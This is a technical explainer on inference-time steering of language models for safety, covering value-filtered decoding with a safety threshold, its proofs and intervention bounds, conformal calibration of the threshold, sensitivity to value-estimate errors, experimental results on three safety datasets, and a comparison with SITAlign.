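An assumption of the theory also fails in mathematics. A program solving a new problem has no answer key, so the network has to supply the final weights as well as the intermediate ones. Changing the network's sharpness therefore changes both the distribution that SMC approaches and how efficiently SMC approaches it.

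The result comes from only ten problems and one pair of models, so it can't establish a general rule, but it is evidence against judging a value network for mathematics by how well it reproduces the target distribution. Sampling close to the target is sufficient for getting correct answers, since a sampler within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target gives a correct answer at least $1-\delta$ of the time, but it isn't necessary.

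Loula and colleagues found that the methods closest to the target also tended to score best, but they measured closeness by KL divergence in the direction that penalises producing texts the target excludes. By that measure, the estimates that favour algebra are better than the uniform ones, because the penalty is small for leaving out geometry and large for writing wrong answers. Their evidence also comes from one representative problem per task, and in the molecule task resampling raised the score without a significant change in divergence.

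Some targets do require the right proportions. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" by multiplying the probabilities GPT-2 gave to each completion. Doing this token by token overrated bland completions such as "a great guy", while multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". The whole-completion scores correlated at 0.96 with those from a prompt asking for someone who is both, compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token scores. In their larger tests, adding particles could also improve task performance. For mathematics, Golowich and colleagues suggest the weaker goal of covering some part of the target instead of coming close to all of it.

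## Value-filtered decoding and the use of a safety threshold

Exact proportions matter less when most of the base model's replies are already acceptable. Einbinder and colleagues used prompts from three safety datasets, and the unsteered model replied safely to 76–86% of them. Controlled decoding also changes the next-token probabilities for these safe replies, which can make them less helpful without making them safer. Value-filtered decoding, published in May 2026, intervenes only when the estimated chance of a safe ending drops below a threshold.

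### Removing tokens below a threshold

Here the value $V(s)$ is the probability that the base model's finished reply will be safe. At each step, the method removes every token that would lead to a value below a threshold $c$, then rescales the probabilities of the others:

$$\pi_c(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi(z \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(sz) \ge c\}}{Z_c(s)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z_c(s)$ is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. This rule solves the problem

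$$\min_\mu\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \mu(z \mid s) = 0 \text{ whenever } V(sz) < c.$$

For any $\mu$ that meets the condition, its divergence from $\pi$ equals its divergence from $\pi_c$ plus $\log(1/Z_c(s))$. The second term doesn't depend on $\mu$, so $\mu = \pi_c$ minimizes the divergence from $\pi$.

Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 0.97, 0.9 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 removes the third token, and the first remains 3.5 times as likely as the second. Exponential steering with $\lambda = 10$ also nearly eliminates the third token, but it makes the first about seven times as likely as the second, even though both usually lead to safe replies.

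The filter isn't designed to sample from the base distribution conditioned on safety. In the A/B example, where the values are 0.01 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 removes A, while exact conditioning would give it a probability of 15%. A threshold of 0.005 leaves A's probability at 90%. Masking is the limiting case where the threshold is just above zero, so it removes only the tokens that can't lead to a valid text.

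### Why exact filtering cannot lower safety

Let $V_c(s)$ be the probability of a safe reply when the filtered model writes the rest. Einbinder and colleagues prove that $V_c(s) \ge V(s)$ by working backwards from the end of the text. The two are equal for a finished reply. If the inequality holds after every permitted next token, then

$$V_c(s) = \sum_z \pi_c(z \mid s)\,V_c(sz) \;\ge\; \sum_z \pi_c(z \mid s)\,V(sz) \;\ge\; \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,V(sz) = V(s).$$

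The last inequality holds because the filter removes only the lowest values, which can't reduce the average of the rest.

If the values are exact and the prompt's own value is at least the threshold $c$, every filtered reply is safe for any positive $c$, however low. A finished reply has a value of 0 or 1, so the filter blocks any last token that would complete an unsafe reply. At least one token also passes the filter at every step, because the averaging property implies that if the current value is at least $c$, some next token has a value of at least $c$.

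A lower threshold would then only delay the intervention. The delay could still produce awkward text, as masking does when it forces a last-minute correction. But any loss of safety from lowering the threshold must come from errors in the value estimates.

### A bound on unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the filter blocks a token in a reply that would have ended safely. Some safe replies pass through low-value prefixes, for example when a reply begins to comply with a harmful request and then refuses.

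The bound uses the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$. Among replies that end safely, the probability of the next token is $\pi(z \mid s)\,V(sz)/V(s)$, by the exact steering rule. The average of the next odds over those replies is therefore

$$\sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,\frac{V(sz)}{V(s)}\cdot\frac{1 - V(sz)}{V(sz)} = \frac{1 - V(s)}{V(s)}.$$

If no value is exactly zero, the factors $V(sz)$ cancel, and the averaging property gives the right-hand side. So among safe replies, the odds of an unsafe ending stay the same on average from one token to the next.

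Ville's inequality limits how often such a quantity can become large. A gambler who plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever multiplying the starting money by $k$. Here the odds start at $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the prompt's probability of a safe reply, and the filter intervenes when they exceed $(1-c)/c$. The probability that it disturbs a safe reply is therefore at most

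$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose every prompt gets a safe reply 95% of the time, so the odds of an unsafe one start at 1 to 19. A threshold of 0.5 means even odds, which are 19 times the starting odds, so the filter disturbs at most 1 in 19 safe replies, or about 5.3%. A threshold of 0.05 means odds of 19 to 1 that the reply will be unsafe, which are 361 times the starting odds, so the limit falls to about 0.28%. Each limit applies to the whole reply, regardless of its length.

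When prompts differ, Einbinder and colleagues average $(1-p)/p$ over the prompts that led to safe replies. Safer prompts count more in this average, so it equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe replies. If 84% of all replies are safe, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 19% of the safe replies, and a threshold of 0.05 disturbs at most 1%.

### Calibration on safe replies

A learned estimate generally doesn't satisfy the averaging property, so the bound no longer holds. If random errors independently pushed the estimate below the threshold at one token in 1,000, a safe reply of 500 tokens would have a 39% chance of being disturbed.

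The network in these experiments reads the base model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model predicts the next token. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 replies each. The network scores a random safe reply above a random unsafe one about 95% of the time, even when it reads only the first quarter of each reply. But the scores are inaccurate as probabilities, differing from the observed frequency of safe endings by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. One likely cause is that the training loss gives unsafe replies more than twice the weight of safe ones, which inflates the predicted odds of harm.

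Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe of the same kind with a different training aim. For an unsafe reply, its loss puts more weight on the tokens with the highest predicted risk, so that the probe doesn't learn from the reply's label to rate a harmless opening as dangerous. This suits a monitor that should react when harmful content appears, but it is less suitable for estimating value, because a harmless opening that often leads to harm should already have a low value.

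To restore a limit on unnecessary interventions, Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the threshold on safe replies that they kept out of training:

1. For each reply, record the lowest value estimate at any token. The filter would disturb the reply if this minimum is below the threshold.
2. Choose a target rate $\alpha$ for unnecessary interventions.
3. With $n$ safe replies, raise the threshold as far as possible while at most $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1$ of the minima are below it.

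With 860 safe replies and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 43rd lowest minimum. A new safe reply is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the ranking, so the chance that its minimum is below the threshold is at most 43 in 861, just under 5%. This bound depends only on the ranking, so it holds for any value network, however inaccurate.

The procedure applies a general theorem from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The theorem requires a loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold moves, which holds here because raising the threshold can only disturb more replies. The new replies must also come from the same source as the calibration replies, so the guarantee no longer applies if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

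The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration data and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). With 860 replies, the true rate for a particular threshold would typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of the 5% target. The rate can differ more between kinds of prompt, because the guarantee averages over prompts too. For example, the filter could disturb half of the safe replies about medication and hardly any about cooking.

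Calibration doesn't restore the safety theorem's guarantee, because a network that scores replies at random can meet the same 5% target without flagging more unsafe replies than safe ones.

### Sensitivity to value errors

Suppose every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true value. For exponential steering, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the next-token distributions with exact and estimated values is at most

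$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\right).$$

With errors of up to 0.1, the bound is about 0.46 when $\lambda = 10$ and only 0.10 when $\lambda = 2$. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for whole texts weighted by a power of a verifier's score, with the error measured in the logarithm of the score. If each text's score is within 10% of the ideal one and the power is 10, the bound is about 0.48.

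For the filter, an error matters only if it moves a value across the threshold. Let $M_+$ be the base probability of tokens with values less than $\eta$ above the threshold, and $M_-$ that of tokens up to $\eta$ below it. The largest possible one-step distance is

$$\max\left\{\frac{M_+}{Z_c},\ \frac{M_-}{Z_c - M_+ + M_-}\right\}.$$

If the threshold is 0.5 and all values are 0.1 or 0.9, errors of 0.1 have no effect. Suppose instead that one token has a base probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.55, and another has a probability of 0.4 and a value of 0.9. Underestimating the first token's value by 0.1 removes that token and gives a distance of 0.6, which is larger than with exponential steering even at $\lambda = 10$.

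Most single tokens probably change the chance of a safe ending very little, so when a prefix's value is near the threshold, many of its continuations may also have values near it.

In one simulation, 50 tokens had evenly spaced values, but most of the base probability was on tokens with values around 0.4. The threshold was 0.55, and every value estimate was shifted by 0.1 toward the threshold. The filter then put 86% of its probability on tokens it should have removed. Its average token value was still 0.04 higher than that of exponential steering. However, exponential steering only had to reach the threshold on average, while the filter required every token to reach it, so the filter would have had the higher average even without estimation errors.

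Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the network's estimates. Filtering produced more safe replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and noise level (counting zero noise as a level). But they ran controlled decoding at $\lambda = 0.2$, where raising a token's value from 0 to 1 multiplies its odds by only 1.22, so the estimates had little effect on its output even before noise was added. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest noise lowered the filter's share of safe replies from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%, so the filter was still safer but no less sensitive to noise.

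### When no token passes

Estimation errors can also leave the filter without a permitted token. In practice, the program samples candidates from the base model instead of scoring the whole vocabulary. It draws one token and accepts it if its estimated value reaches the threshold. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest estimate, even though it is below the threshold.

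With 40 candidates, this fallback rate was below 10% in every setting except the most aggressive one on HH-RLHF, where it was 68%. Drawing 80 candidates didn't reduce that rate, which suggests that almost no suitable tokens existed at those points. Choosing the highest of 40 noisy scores also favours overestimates, as in blockwise selection.

Fadeeva and colleagues sample reasoning steps instead of always choosing the one with the top score. Their program proposes up to five candidates for each step and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight $w$, which combines two verifier scores. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random in proportion to $w/(1-w)$. This corrects for the tendency of rejected candidates to have low weights, so the error shrinks as the number of candidates grows. The program used this fallback in an average of 46% of steps with the weakest guidance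 and 71% with the strongest.

### Results on three safety datasets

The base models were Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B, and the prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The other steering methods were ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, and all three used the filter's value network. CARDS accepts or rejects tokens with a probability that depends on a value target, which rises over the course of the reply.

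The table shows the filter's results on HH-RLHF with 40 candidates. Unsteered replies were safe 84% of the time.

| Target rate of unnecessary interventions | Unchanged replies | Safe replies | Helpful replies | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
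| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

The measured rate of unnecessary interventions was close to the target on all three datasets, but large safety gains required high targets. Raising the share of safe replies from 84% to 93.5% required a target of 45%, at which the filter may intervene in almost half of the replies that were already safe.

The results at the 5% target show that a filter can detect unsafe replies without making them safe. The filter changed about 17% of all replies. If it kept to its target, safe replies that it changed made up at most about 4% of the total, so it must have changed roughly three quarters of the unsafe ones. Yet the share of safe replies didn't rise. The BeaverTails figures imply the same. At this low threshold, the filter apparently blocked one harmful token and then often let the reply continue to an unsafe ending. With exact values, every changed reply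 would have ended safely.

Some interventions made a safe reply unsafe. In one example, the base model refused to explain how to make Molotov cocktails, while the filtered reply began to describe one.

Einbinder and colleagues report that the filter's replies were the most similar to the base model's at a given level of safety. The other methods changed every reply. Controlled decoding did so partly because it samples 40 candidate tokens and then draws again among them, so it would usually write a different text even with $\lambda = 0$. The filter keeps the base model's first draw whenever that token passes.

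The filter's advantage in helpfulness was smaller. It matched or beat the other methods on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness measure counts any refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful, so some decline in the score is unavoidable when safety improves.

The same Llama model labelled the training replies and judged the final ones, so the value network may have learned some of that judge's mistakes. The researchers checked 280 examples and agreed with the judge on 91.4% of them.

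### SITAlign and thresholds on averages

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, also uses thresholds, but applies them to averages instead of single tokens. Its method, SITAlign, maximises a primary reward such as helpfulness while keeping secondary rewards such as harmlessness above set levels. At each step it aims to solve

$$\max_\mu\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}[Q_1(s,z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}[Q_i(s,z)] \ge b_i \text{ for each secondary reward } i,$$

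where $Q_i(s,z)$ is the expected final reward after token $z$, estimated from rollouts with Transfer $Q^*$. The solution is exponential steering with a weighted sum of the rewards:

$$\mu(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(z \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\big(Q_1(s,z) + \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i Q_i(s,z)\big)\Big).$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the prefix. Each weight is just large enough for its constraint to meet its threshold, and is zero if the constraint already holds.

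Suppose the safety threshold is 0.9, and one token always leads to a safe reply while another never does. SITAlign's constraint allows the second token 10% of the time, because average safety is still 0.9, whereas a filter with the same threshold removes the second token.

The two kinds of threshold also guarantee different things about finished replies. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if a method keeps the average value at or above $c$ at every prefix it can reach, the average reward of its finished replies is also at least $c$. At the last token the value is the reward, so the condition applies directly to the finished reply. With an average threshold of 0.9, one reply in ten may still be unsafe, while an exact filter would allow none. For graded rewards such as humour, an average may be enough for a developer.

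SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation to compute its weights, because repeating the exact optimisation at every token would take too long. The approximation can miss the threshold. Suppose two equally likely tokens have safety values of 0 and 1, the primary reward is zero for both, $\beta$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.6. The correct weight is about 0.41. Applied to this one constraint, the approximation gives 0.2, which raises the average safety value to only 0.55.

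*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* chose its harmlessness threshold partly by comparing rewards with GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of replies harmless when their reward was at least −12 on a scale from −36 to 0, so the paper argues that raising the reward further brings little benefit. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of replies that GPT-4 rated at least as helpful as the baseline's was 22.3% higher for SITAlign than for MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of rewards. MOD scored higher on harmlessness, where SITAlign aimed only for a rate of 50%. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved harmlessness up to a point but made the replies less helpful.

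The theory behind SITAlign bounds the loss in a combined score that adds the rewards and any violations of the thresholds. One of the two bounds includes the size of the largest weight and the largest threshold, and it doesn't shrink even if the approximate weights are exact. Neither bound limits how often a finished reply falls below a threshold.
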